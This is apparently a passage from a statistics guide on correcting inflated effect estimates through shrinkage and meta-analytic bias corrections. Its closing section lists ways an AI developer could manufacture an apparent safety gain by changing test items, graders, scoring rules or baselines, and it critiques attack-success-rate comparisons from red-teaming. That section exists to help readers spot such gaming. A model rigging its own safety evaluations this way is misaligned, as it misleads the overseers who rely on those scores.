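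The trial is strong evidence against a first-year advantage of 20% or more in these journals. It is weaker evidence about longer periods, because a researcher who finds a paper through free access must still complete and publish a study before the citation appears. Most physiologists who publish may also work at universities with subscriptions, so open access would give them little they couldn't already read. The gap between the trial and Eysenbach's study may therefore reflect differences between journals as well as self-selection. Later observational studies have not settled the question, and *Citation advantage for open access articles in European Radiology* (2019) cites conflicting results from oncology and dentistry.

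Random assignment should make authors' self-citation habits similar in both groups, so it removes most of the bias discussed above. Self-citations can still make a real effect look smaller, because authors don't need open access to cite their own work. If open access raised outside citations by 20% and self-citations made up 40% of the total in the first year, the total would rise by only 12%. Davis and colleagues didn't include a separate term for self-citations in their model. Excluding self-citations from a trial like theirs would make a real effect easier to detect.

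### Preprints, shared data and shared code

*An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints* (Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2024) estimated three such advantages from 121,999 papers published between 2018 and 2023. More than 80% of the papers came from the open-access publisher PLOS.

| Practice | Citation advantage | Largest earlier estimates they cite |
|---|---|---|
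| Posting a preprint | 20.2% | fivefold |
| Sharing data in an online repository | 4.3% | 25% |
| Sharing code | not significant | threefold |

They adjusted for field, year and month of publication, the number of authors and references, the authors' average h-index, and whether the paper appeared in a PLOS journal and in *PLOS ONE* in particular. They did not exclude self-citations or use author fixed effects. Adjusting for h-index accounts for how prominent the authors are, but not for how often they cite themselves. If self-citations made up 15% of the citations to preprinted papers and 10% of those to other papers, excluding them would reduce the 20.2% advantage to 13.5%. With shares of 25% and 10%, the advantage would disappear. The published figures don't show which scenario is closer to the truth.

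The coefficient for preprints was 0.184, and exp(0.184) − 1 gives the 20.2%. Its standard error of 0.006 implies a 95% interval of about 19% to 22%. But a version of the model that gives less weight to outlying papers gave a coefficient of 0.155, or 16.8%, which is outside that interval. With so many papers, the choice of model matters more than sampling error, and self-selection may matter more than either.

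Colavizza and colleagues' main model was an ordinary regression on the logarithm of citations plus one, not a negative binomial regression, though they checked the results with other models. Adding one avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but it means the 20.2% increase applies to citations plus one. For a paper that would otherwise have two citations, the median in their data, citations plus one would rise from 3 to 3.6, so citations would rise from 2 to 2.6. That is a 30% increase, but less than one extra citation. They also add the preprint and data advantages to get 24.5% for papers with both. Because the model is logarithmic, the effects multiply, so the figure should be 1.202 × 1.043 − 1, or 25.4%.

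The estimate leaves out citations of the preprint itself, because the preprint has a different identifier from the article. If people keep citing the preprint after the article appears, the true advantage is larger than 20.2%. Preprinted papers also had the head start described above, which the adjustment for publication date doesn't remove.

The result for shared data shows how much such estimates can depend on the sample. An earlier study with similar methods found a 25% advantage for data in a repository, about six times the new figure. Colavizza and colleagues suggest that their smaller, more uniform set of papers may explain the difference. PLOS requires most authors to share data, so using a repository may distinguish a paper less there than in other journals. PLOS also funded the study, had a role in its design and analysis, and employed three of its seven authors. PLOS had an interest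 in high figures because it encourages all three practices, but the study reports lower figures than much of the earlier work.

The model has one coefficient for sharing code at all (0.099) and another for where the code is (−0.110 for code shared online). The first is not significant, but its standard error is large (0.105), mainly because only 53 of the 14,609 papers that shared code had no recorded location. The sum of the two is more informative for code shared online. It is −0.011, or about 1% fewer citations, which is far from a threefold advantage. Researchers who reuse code may cite or link to the code itself, and a count of citations to the paper doesn't include that credit.

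## Shrink a single reported estimate

Controls for self-citation and self-selection make a comparison fairer, but the estimate can still be too high because of how it reached the reader. Journals prefer significant results, authors put their largest effects in the abstract, and readers remember the striking ones. Estimates that chance pushed upwards are more likely to be published, highlighted and remembered, so the ones readers know about are too large on average, even if every study was honest and well run. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving an estimate towards what is typical of similar studies, by an amount that depends on the estimate's standard error.

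### The exaggeration ratio

Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations, and a study measures it with a standard error of 0.20. If many teams ran this study, their estimates would average 0.20. But an estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 0.20 = 0.39 from zero, almost twice the true effect, so no significant estimate could be correct.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The cutoff of 0.39 is 0.96 standard errors above the true effect. A normally distributed estimate lands above that point 16.9% of the time, and below −0.39 about 0.2% of the time, so the study's power is 17%. The average of the estimates above the cutoff is the true effect plus the standard error times the height of the normal curve at 0.96, divided by the area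 beyond it:

0.20 + 0.20 × (0.252 / 0.169) = 0.50

The exaggeration ratio is therefore 0.50 / 0.20, or 2.5. The few significant estimates in the wrong direction hardly change it. A more precise study of the same effect exaggerates much less:

| Standard error | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 8% | 0.96 | 4.8 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 52% | 0.28 | 1.4 |
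| 0.071 | 80% | 0.22 | 1.1 |

Halving the standard error takes about four times as many participants. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the exaggeration ratio always falls as power rises. A stricter cutoff produces fewer false alarms, but they proved that it also increases the ratio for the estimates that pass. At the 0.005 level, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets for novel claims, the ratio in this example would be 3.2.

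When power is below 50%, the 95% confidence intervals around significant estimates contain the true effect less than 95% of the time (84% in the example). A team that plans its next study around the estimate of 0.50 will also make that study far too small, because a study with 80% power to detect an effect of 0.50 has only about 20% power to detect one of 0.20.

Gelman and Carlin apply the calculation to a 2007 paper by Kanazawa, based on 2,972 respondents to an American survey. Among the firstborn children of the most attractive parents, 56% were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The eight-point difference was significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But earlier research on the sex ratio at birth had mostly found differences of about one point or less. If the true difference were one point, significant estimates would be eight times too large on average, and 19% of them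 would have the wrong sign. If it were 0.1 points, they would be 77 times too large, and 46% would have the wrong sign. Either way, the average significant estimate would be about eight points, so Kanazawa's figure is almost no help in estimating the size of the true difference.

Statisticians disagree about how useful the ratio is. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, argues that it doesn't help researchers design studies or interpret results, and that they would learn more from the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have been significant (0.39 in the example). Gelman replied that he still recommends the calculation wherever people select results by significance, though he seldom uses it himself because he seldom selects that way. Both accept that selection inflates estimates. The ratio is hard to apply because it depends on the true effect,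 which is what the reader wants to know. A reader can't divide a reported 0.50 by 2.5, for example, because the 2.5 was calculated by assuming a true effect of 0.20. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) also points out that any particular significant result may be close to the truth.

### How much effects shrink on replication

Replications give a rough idea of how inflated published effects are. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, reported 100 replications of studies from three leading psychology journals. The teams usually repeated the last experiment in an article, used the original materials where they could, and registered their plans in advance. They converted each result to a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The average correlation fell from 0.40 in the original studies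 to 0.20 in the replications, and the share of results that were statistically significant fell from 97% to 36%.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, covered more fields, with 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, a fall of 58% (95% confidence interval 44% to 65%). Of the 157 papers for which they could compare correlations, 80% had a smaller effect in the replication. They also report an 82% fall in shared variance, which is the same result expressed as the square of the correlation.

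A fixed rule such as "multiply by 0.4" would be a mistake, because the decline differed a lot between kinds of study. When replicators collected new data, the median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11, but when they used existing datasets that the original team had not analysed, it fell only from 0.13 to 0.10. In education it fell from 0.15 to 0.11, though that is based on only 13 papers. The medians also combine effects that held up with effects that disappeared, and halving would be wrong for both. Some replications may have missed a real effect because they used different participants or settings.

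Tyner's team replicated only positive results, so some decline in effect size was inevitable, but the team's selection probably added little to it. In a subsample of 200 papers, about 90% of claims were significant, which suggests that authors and journals had already filtered out most nonsignificant ones. The Open Science Collaboration found that the strength of the original evidence predicted replication success better than the experience of either the original or the replication team. That favours discounting an estimate according to its size relative to its standard error.

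### Preregistered studies

Preregistering a study means publishing its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which leaves less room to choose a favorable analysis afterwards. If selection inflates effects, preregistered studies should report smaller ones. In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found a median correlation of 0.16 in 93 preregistered psychology studies and 0.36 in 900 that were not preregistered.

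Schäfer and Schwarz attribute the gap to publication bias and questionable research practices, but the two groups of studies also differed in subject and method. Experiments made up 47% of the preregistered studies and 20% of the others. Clinical populations appeared in 1% of the preregistered studies and 23% of the others. Separate groups of people were compared in 71% of the preregistered studies and 43% of the others, which more often measured the same people repeatedly. Schäfer and Schwarz's own results show that effects differ greatly between designs and branches of psychology. Their 900 studies without preregistration were also sampled from psychology's whole history, whereas preregistration is recent.

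The gap is much smaller between studies of similar topics from the same year. Across 193 such pairs, the median correlation was 0.28 with preregistration and 0.30 without, and the averages (0.29 and 0.36) did not differ significantly. Those pairs exclude registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results, so publication bias may have inflated the correlations in both groups. Selection probably explains some of the gap between 0.16 and 0.36, but nobody can say how much, so the ratio of those two numbers is not a usable discount.

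### The shrinkage formula

To shrink an estimate, the reader first needs a prior, a description of how large true effects tend to be in similar studies. The simplest prior is a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation, τ (tau). If s is the standard error of the new estimate, then

shrunk estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The weight w is close to 1 when the study is precise and close to 0 when its standard error is large compared with the spread of true effects.

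In this example, the reported effect is 0.50 with a standard error (s) of 0.20, and the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (τ) of 0.25. This prior implies that about 95% of true effects lie between −0.49 and 0.49. The weight on the reported effect is 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.04) = 0.61, so the estimate shrinks to 0.61 × 0.50, or about 0.30. The posterior standard deviation, which measures the remaining uncertainty, is the square root of τ²s² / (τ² + s²), or 0.16. The 95% interval changes from 0.11 to 0.89 before shrinkage to about 0 to 0.61 after it.

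Van Zwet and Cator explain why an unbiased estimate can still need shrinking. If a study were repeated many times with the same true effect, the ordinary estimate would be right on average and the shrunk one would be too small. But a reader of a published figure knows only the result, and has to consider all the true effects that could lie behind it. Averaged over those effects, the shrunk estimate is right and the ordinary one is too large.

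### An allowance for bias

The formula so far corrects only for sampling error. The reader can also allow for bias, such as that from a developer's own test, by stating how large it probably is and how uncertain that guess is. The expected bias comes off the estimate, and its variance joins the variance from sampling:

shrunk estimate = w × (estimate − expected bias) + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = τ² / (τ² + s² + σ²)

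Here σ is the standard deviation of the bias. Suppose the reader expects a bias of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The corrected estimate is 0.40. Its variance is 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625, which equals the prior variance, so the weight is one half and the estimate shrinks to 0.20. The posterior standard deviation rises to 0.18 because a study that may be biased is less informative, and the 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 0.55.

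These inputs are only illustrative and don't come from any particular field. Changing them one at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the example | Sampling error only | With the bias allowance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Prior standard deviation 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Prior standard deviation 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Prior mean 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Standard error 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

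The last row describes a study about 16 times as large. Its estimate hardly shrinks when we allow only for sampling error, but falls to 0.29 when we also allow for bias. An even larger study would not raise that figure, because adding participants doesn't remove the bias.

A reader who suspects bias but doesn't know its direction can set the expected bias to 0 and keep the standard deviation of 0.15. The original estimate then shrinks to 0.25. This is lower than 0.30, even though the bias is equally likely to go in either direction, because the study gets less weight.

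### Where the numbers can come from

For medical trials, a large collection of past results can supply the prior. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, took one main result from each of 23,747 randomised trials in Cochrane's database of systematic reviews. They divided each estimate by its standard error, then removed the spread that sampling error would produce to infer how the true effects must be distributed. Median power was only 13%. Investigators design most trials to have high power to detect a benefit that doctors would care about, but many treatments turn out to have a smaller one, so Van Zwet and colleagues don't conclude that the investigators miscalculated their sample sizes.

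Their prior combines four normal distributions with different spreads, so it shrinks weak results by a larger percentage than strong ones. With a standard error of 0.20, an estimate of 0.50 shrinks by about 32%, to 0.34, but an estimate of 1.00 shrinks by only about 14%. A single normal prior would shrink both by the same percentage.

Using this prior means treating the new trial as a typical member of the Cochrane collection, and van Zwet and colleagues expect many statisticians to object to that. A reader who knows more about the treatment should use a narrower set of studies. For a nudge, the 126 trials from government nudge units are more relevant than thousands of drug trials. The set should also be as complete as possible. Van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million results from the medical index Medline and found a striking shortage of non-significant ones. A prior based on a set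 with that gap would be too wide and would shrink new estimates too little.

Evidence about bias is scarcer. In 2009 the statisticians Rebecca Turner, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed a formal method in which assessors compare each study with an idealised version and judge how far each flaw could have moved the result. They consider flaws in how the investigators ran the study separately from differences between the study and the reader's question. Comparisons between types of study can inform these judgements. For example, developers' evaluations of education programmes found effects 1.7 times as large as independent evaluations did. At that ratio, a developer's estimate of 0.50 would correspond to an independent estimate of 0.29, which implies a bias of about 0.21. The ratio is an average over few programmes, so the bias allowance for a single study needs a wide standard deviation.

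### Objections to shrinking

Critics can fairly call the prior arbitrary, and in the table, changing its standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.50 moves the estimate from 0.10 to 0.43. But taking the reported 0.50 at face value also implies a prior, one with an unlimited standard deviation. Few readers believe, as that prior implies, that an effect of 50 standard deviations is as plausible as one of 0.5. It is more honest to choose a prior before looking at the result, explain where it came from, and show how the estimate changes under a wider and a narrower one. If a decision depends on which reasonable prior the reader picks, the study is too weak to settle it.

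Shrinkage also underestimates unusually large effects. If the true effect is 0.50, studies like the one in the example will produce shrunk estimates that average 0.30. A reader with good independent reasons to expect a large effect should use a prior with a higher mean. More data also reduces the underestimation, because the prior matters less as the standard error falls.

Another objection is that nothing justifies a fixed discount for preprints, and this is consistent with the earlier comparisons with published trials. Every original study in the two replication projects had appeared in a journal, so a reader who halved effects from preprints and accepted those from journals would miss most of the inflation. The formula has no term for publication status, so a preprint and its journal version should shrink by the same amount if they have the same estimate, standard error and flaws.

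The hardest mistake to avoid is discounting the same fault twice. Someone might divide 0.50 by the exaggeration ratio of 2.5 to get 0.20 and then shrink that to 0.12, but shrinkage already corrects for selection for significance. A journal that publishes only significant results would publish an estimate of 0.50 whether the true effect was 0.1 or 0.6, so readers who have seen the estimate learn nothing more about the effect from the journal's policy. This holds only if the prior describes all the effects that researchers study, including those that never reach a journal. The same reasoning applies when a reader picks the largest of many different effects, or a developer picks the best of several versions of an AI model, provided the prior describes all the candidates.

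The formula treats the reported estimate as a single ordinary measurement, so it doesn't correct for a team that measures one effect several times and reports only the highest result. With six independent attempts, each with a standard error of 0.20, that result would be about 0.25 too high on average, and the reader has to include the extra 0.25 in the bias allowance. The allowance should also cover bias from a test built around the developer's product. Declines found in replications reflect sampling error, selection and bias together, so a reader who uses them to choose the prior or the bias allowance shouldn't also subtract them from the result.

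## Correct a set of studies for selective reporting

Shrinkage adjusts a single estimate using a prior. When several studies have measured the same effect, the relation between their results and their sample sizes can also indicate selective reporting, because it often changes when unfavourable results are missing. Statisticians have developed several corrections based on this relation, each with a different assumption about how the results went missing.

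### Pooling

A meta-analysis combines estimates from several studies into a weighted average. The fixed-effect method, also called common-effect, assumes that all the studies estimate the same true effect. It weights each one by 1/s², where s is its standard error. Here are five invented studies:

| Study | Standard error | Effect | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1% |
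| B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 2% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 5% |
| D | 0.10 | 0.25 | 18% |
| E | 0.05 | 0.175 | 74% |

The fixed-effect average is 0.21, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.30. A simple average, which counts every study equally, would be 0.42.

The random-effects method assumes true effects differ between studies, with a standard deviation of τ, and weights each study by 1/(s² + τ²). The usual estimate of τ for these five studies is only 0.04, which gives an average of 0.23. If τ were 0.20, study E's share would drop from 74% to 34% and the average would rise to 0.32. Exaggerated results in small studies can therefore distort random-effects averages more. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* treats a large gap between the two averages as a warning sign.

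Pooling reduces random error because estimates that are too high offset estimates that are too low, but it can't remove an error that the studies share. In the earlier example of a treatment with a true effect of 0.20, the significant estimates averaged 0.50. If journals published only those, a meta-analysis of 100 such studies would report about 0.50, with an interval from roughly 0.46 to 0.54. More studies would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The same happens if every study uses the same test that exaggerates the effect, or if one team wrote most of the studies.

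### Funnel plots and Egger's test

A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with its effect on one axis and its standard error on the other. Large studies should cluster near the average and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming a funnel. If small studies with low or negative effects were never reported, one side of the funnel is empty.

Egger's test checks for this with a regression, weighted towards the precise studies:

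effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

If small and large studies find similar effects, the slope b₁ is near zero. Unlike real studies, the five invented studies lie exactly on a line, with a slope of 1.5. If we take their standard errors as exact, the slope has a standard error of 0.72 and is only just significant.

*Effect Sizes, Power, and Biases in Intelligence Research* (Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues, 2020) examined 131 meta-analyses and found that smaller studies reported larger effects on average, though not in every meta-analysis. This pattern is consistent with selective reporting but doesn't prove it, because small studies can also find larger effects for legitimate reasons. A small trial may recruit the sickest patients, who have the most to gain, or deliver treatment more carefully than a large trial can. Researchers who expect a large effect, perhaps from a pilot study, also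 have good reason to plan a smaller sample.

Sometimes the pattern comes from how the standard error is calculated. The usual standard error of a correlation depends on the correlation itself, so with 60 participants it is about 0.13 for a correlation of 0.10 and 0.08 for one of 0.60. Two studies of equal size then appear to differ in precision, and a test based on those standard errors can mislead. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* recommends converting correlations to Fisher's z, whose standard error depends only on sample size, or using the sample size directly.

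### Trim and fill

Trim and fill assumes that the studies with the lowest effects are missing. It removes the studies with the highest effects, recalculates the centre from the rest, then puts the removed studies back along with an invented mirror image of each. In the example, a common version removes A, B and C, gets a centre of 0.19, and adds invented studies with effects of −0.32, −0.17 and −0.02 when it puts them back. The final average is 0.19, only slightly below the original 0.21.

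The behavioural science blog Data Colada points out that in most fields a study's p-value, not its effect size, determines whether it is published. In the blog's simulations, trim and fill performed poorly even when publication depended on effect size, as the method assumes. It worked well only when few studies were missing, which is when correction is least needed.

### PET and PEESE

The precision-effect test (PET) uses the same regression as Egger's test but takes the intercept b₀ as the corrected effect. This is the effect the line predicts for a study with a standard error of zero. For the five studies, the line is

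effect = 0.10 + 1.5 × standard error

so PET gives 0.10, less than half the fixed-effect average. It is also lower than any of the five results, because no study has a standard error of zero and the method has to extrapolate. The 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.24, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with the uncorrected 0.21.

A straight line describes the bias well when the true effect is zero, because a significant positive estimate then averages about 2.3 times its standard error, whatever the size of the study. When there is a real effect, large studies usually reach significance without luck, so the bias from selection stays close to zero for precise studies and rises steeply for imprecise ones. A companion method, PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard error), allows for this by replacing the standard error in the regression with its square. It gives 0.18 for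 the five studies.

Analysts usually combine the two into PET-PEESE, which uses PEESE if PET's intercept differs from zero at p < 0.10 and PET otherwise. In the example, p is about 0.15, so the estimate is PET's 0.10. If the intercept's standard error had been 0.060 rather than 0.069, the estimate would have been PEESE's 0.18.

PET can also correct far too much. Researchers sometimes p-hack, trying several analyses until one is significant. If they stop as soon as they succeed, small studies will report effects of about twice their standard errors. Plotted against those standard errors, the effects lie on a line through zero even if the treatment works. *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025), a Replication Index blog post, reports a simulation in which PET estimated a true effect of 0.2 as −0.4.

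The regression also relies on the reported standard errors, and some analysis choices make those too small. *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research* found in simulations that even modest understatement of standard errors makes weighting by 1/s² unreliable. It proposes a remedy, MAIVE, which uses sample size to predict what each standard error should have been.

### Selection models

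A selection model assumes that a result's chance of publication depends on its p-value. For instance, nonsignificant results might be one-fifth as likely to be published as significant ones. For any possible true effect, the model gives the probability that a study of a given size would be published, and fitting the model to the data takes this probability into account. Under the model, published results from small studies of weak effects therefore tend to be exaggerated.

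With the one-fifth assumption, the estimate for the five studies is 0.19. If nonsignificant results are one-twentieth as likely to appear, it is 0.17. With enough studies, the model can estimate this ratio from the data, but with few studies the analyst has to set it in advance. *Neglect of publication bias compromises meta-analyses of educational research* then recommends trying a range of values, which shows how the estimate depends on the severity of the bias but doesn't provide a single best guess. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) cites similar advice from McShane and colleagues, who would use selection models to explore different degrees of bias rather than to produce one corrected figure.

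| Method | Assumption | Estimate for the five studies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effect | Nothing is missing and there is one true effect | 0.21 |
| Random effects | Nothing is missing and true effects vary | 0.23 |
| Trim and fill | The lowest effects are missing | 0.19 |
| Selection model | Nonsignificant results are one-fifth as likely to appear | 0.19 |
| PEESE | Bias grows with the square of the standard error | 0.18 |
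| PET | Bias grows in proportion to the standard error | 0.10 |

Real selection is more complicated than these models assume. Editors may treat a p-value of 0.06 differently from one of 0.60, or also consider the effect size. In practice, selection models often correct too little, according to Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) in *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis*.

### Averaging over models

An analyst who can choose among these methods can pick the one that gives the answer they prefer. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) avoids the choice by fitting many models and weighting each by how well it predicted the data. The version that Bartoš and colleagues developed has 36 models, which cover every combination of an effect or none, variation between studies or none, and nine treatments of publication bias (no bias, six selection models, PET and PEESE). The starting weights are half for models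 without publication bias, a quarter for selection models and a quarter for PET and PEESE together.

Bartoš and colleagues applied it to nine experiments that the psychologist Daryl Bem presented in 2011 as evidence that people can sense future events. The Bayes factor in the table is how many times better the models with an effect predicted the data than the models without one.

| Corrections included | Bayes factor | Average effect |
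|---|---|---|
| Two selection models that ignore the direction of the effect | 97.9 | 0.15 |
| Six selection models, four of which favour positive results | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| PET and PEESE | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| All eight | 0.48 | 0.04 |

The first row is strong evidence for precognition, and the last is weak evidence against it. Every row uses the same nine experiments, so the results differ only because of assumptions about what went unpublished. Under the combined model, the data were 16 times more likely with publication bias than without it. PET alone gave −0.18, which would mean that people predict the future significantly worse than chance, and this shows how unstable PET is with nine studies.

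The result also depends slightly on the prior for the effect size. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) repeated the 36-model analysis with wider and narrower priors, and the Bayes factor stayed close to or below 1. The free program JASP can run RoBMA from menus, as *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (2025) explains.

Averaging helps only if some of the models resemble what happened. None of the 36 models represents p-hacking directly, and the method overcorrected in simulations with strong p-hacking.

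### Comparison with multi-laboratory replications

Simulations test a correction against an invented publication process. In 2020, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson ran a more realistic test, using 15 psychological effects that had both a meta-analysis and a preregistered replication by many laboratories. Such replications are large, and the teams commit to publishing whatever they find. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) report in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* that the meta-analytic estimates were about three times as large as the replication estimates.

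Kvarven's team tried three corrections. Bartoš and colleagues later compared 12 corrections and an uncorrected random-effects average on the same pairs, with these results among them:

| Method | Average estimate divided by average replication effect | Typical error for one effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random effects, uncorrected | 2.6 | 0.31 |
| Trim and fill (14 pairs) | 2.3 | 0.26 |
| Selection model with one cutoff | 2.2 | 0.25 |
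| PET-PEESE | 1.3 | 0.26 |
| RoBMA with 36 models | 1.2 | 0.16 |

Trim and fill barely helped. PET-PEESE estimates were close to the replication results on average, but their errors for individual effects were nearly as large as those of the other methods. RoBMA did best, though its typical error of 0.16 is about as large as the average effect in the replications. RoBMA's results were also inconclusive about whether an effect existed in 12 of the 15 cases. This is arguably a strength, since the uncorrected method found a significant effect in all seven cases where the replication did not.

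RoBMA's developers calculated its score themselves, and they say they added PET and PEESE partly because PET-PEESE had done well in Kvarven's comparison. The 15 pairs are therefore not an independent test of the new version.

Kvarven's team concluded that the corrections they tried don't fully remove the inflation. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* interprets the same comparison more favourably, because the corrections brought the estimates closer to the replications. Lewis and colleagues object that the team's conclusion is circular, because a correction has failed only if publication bias caused the gap, and other differences between the two kinds of study might have caused it.

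Lewis and colleagues tested whether publication bias could explain the whole gap between meta-analyses and replications. They assumed the worst case, in which every significant positive result might have been published only because of this bias, so they discarded those results and pooled the rest. Across the 13 meta-analyses where this was possible and the original estimate exceeded the replication, the average estimate fell from 0.39 to 0.17. In eight of the 13, the new estimate was still larger than the replication's. They infer that publication bias probably can't explain the whole gap.

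This inference holds only if selection depends on significance alone. In the five-study example, only A and B are nonsignificant, so the "worst case" would be their average, 0.60, almost three times the original. Pressure to report large effects, or to adjust an analysis that falls just short of significance, could inflate the nonsignificant results too.

Even so, some of the gap may be real. Lewis and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which people imagine a friendly meeting with a member of another social group. In the original study, non-Muslim British students imagined meeting a British Muslim. In the multi-laboratory replication, 34 of 35 sites used Muslims as the other group, although the sites were in nine countries where attitudes probably differed. The studies in the meta-analysis had chosen groups to suit local circumstances. In one of Lewis and colleagues' own projects,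 an original effect of 1.49 fell to 0.17 in the first replication, then rose to 0.71 after they removed minor differences in method.

The meta-analyses were still informative, because effects that were larger in them also tended to be larger in the replications (a correlation of 0.72, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.90). But dividing every meta-analytic effect by three would be a mistake, because the sample has only 15 effects, most of them from areas of psychology where context seems to matter.

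### Positive psychology interventions

Positive psychology interventions are exercises meant to increase well-being, such as writing a letter of gratitude. An influential 2009 meta-analysis by Sin and Lyubomirsky reported an average correlation of 0.29 between taking part and well-being, and 0.31 between taking part and reduced depression. A 2013 meta-analysis by Bolier and colleagues found correlations of 0.10 to 0.17.

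White, Uttl and Holder (2019), in *Meta-analyses of positive psychology interventions*, recalculated the effects from the original studies. Sin and Lyubomirsky's 2009 estimate was high partly because they used a simple average, which gives a study of 13 people as much influence as one of 200. After White and colleagues accounted for the larger effects in small studies, the correlation for well-being was about 0.10. That is equivalent to a standardised mean difference of about 0.20, down from about 0.61 in 2009. The effect on depression varied, depended on outliers and was generally not significant.

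In three studies of well-being therapy, the larger studies found lower correlations. On six scales of psychological well-being, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.63 in a study with 16 participants, from 0.01 to 0.22 in one with 20, and from −0.21 to 0.04 in one with 111. The average therefore depends heavily on how much weight the small studies get. The smallest study isn't necessarily wrong, because the participants may have differed between studies.

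Sin and Lyubomirsky noticed that their funnel plot was lopsided. They relied on the fail-safe N, the number of unpublished null results needed to make the average effect nonsignificant. White and colleagues reject this method because it tests only whether the effect would remain significant, not how large it would be. An average that is three times too high can remain significant even after adding hundreds of null results.

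### Preprints and unpublished studies

A meta-analysis should include results from preprints, theses, registries and internal reports, because finding missing results is the best protection against their absence. The grey-literature comparisons found that leaving out these sources usually removes smaller effects. Cochrane (2021) also advises reviewers to include results from sources other than published reports.

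Each study then needs a code for its status, such as journal article, preprint, registry entry or internal report. For internal reports, a second code should show whether an outsider could confirm that the record was complete. A preprint and its journal version count as one study. The search must also be reproducible, because otherwise nobody can tell what it left out. Sin and Lyubomirsky, for example, collected some studies from their own files and from colleagues, which nobody else can repeat.

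The analyst should report the average with and without the unreviewed studies. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis for any decision that could influence the result. If study A in the example is a preprint, removing it leaves the average at 0.21. If study E is an unpublished agency report, removing it raises the average to 0.32. The analyst should then examine study E closely, but the lack of review is a poor reason to drop the most precise study. Fabricated or unverifiable data are a good reason to exclude a study, whether or not it has passed review.

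### When no correction is possible

Cochrane's training material says to test a funnel plot for asymmetry only when there are at least ten studies and they are not all of similar size. PET-PEESE is also unreliable with ten or fewer studies, when true effects vary widely, or when every study has low power. Five real studies would therefore be too few, and the five invented ones here only show the arithmetic. With so few studies, it is better to list every result, try a selection model with preset values, and give most attention to the largest well-run study. Study E alone gives 0.175, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.27.

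You usually can't correct a table of AI benchmark scores for selective reporting, because most such tables give only scores, without standard errors. Egger's test, PET and PEESE need a standard error for every result, and selection models need one to calculate p-values.

A rough standard error for each score, calculated from the number of test questions, isn't enough to correct for selective reporting. Models that answered the same 500 questions have similar standard errors, so there are no small and large studies to compare. The remaining differences come from the scores themselves. A score of 70% has a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points and a score of 90% about 1.3, so a regression would find a pattern even if nobody had hidden any results. The rows also describe different models rather than repeated measurements of one effect. A correction would make sense only for separate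 experiments on the same change, such as one training method tested by several teams on different numbers of questions, with a standard error for each result.

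## Check what a reported AI safety gain measures

Averaging the results of several experiments on one training method makes sense only if they all measured the same thing, and AI safety evaluations often measure different things. A safety gain is a reported improvement on such an evaluation, e.g. a lower rate of harmful or deceptive behaviour. Its size depends on the test as well as the model, so a developer can create or erase a gain by changing the test between two measurements.

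### How an evaluation produces a number

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a chatbot helps with harmful requests. It collects 200 requests and sends them to one version of the model, set up with particular instructions and tools. A grader decides whether each response was harmful. The grader may be a person, a program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help", or another language model. A scoring rule combines these decisions into one figure. The developer compares that figure with a baseline, usually the score of an earlier model or of the same model before some training.

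| Part of the evaluation | A change that would look like a safety gain |
|---|---|
| Test items | Replacing difficult requests with ones the model already refuses |
| Model version, instructions and tools | Adding a cautious instruction that customers' versions won't have |
| Grader | Counting every response that contains an apology as a refusal |
| Scoring rule | Allowing one try per request for the new model and ten for the old one |
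| Baseline | Comparing with a version that had no safety training instead of the one on sale |

### Attack success rates

Researchers often test a model's safety by trying to provoke harmful responses, and report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which they succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when two such rates are comparable. In one published comparison, a new method of attack succeeded for 89% of requests and an established method for 31%. This gap doesn't show which method is better, because the new method's figure came from the most promising of 392 responses to each request and the established method's from a single response. If each response has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

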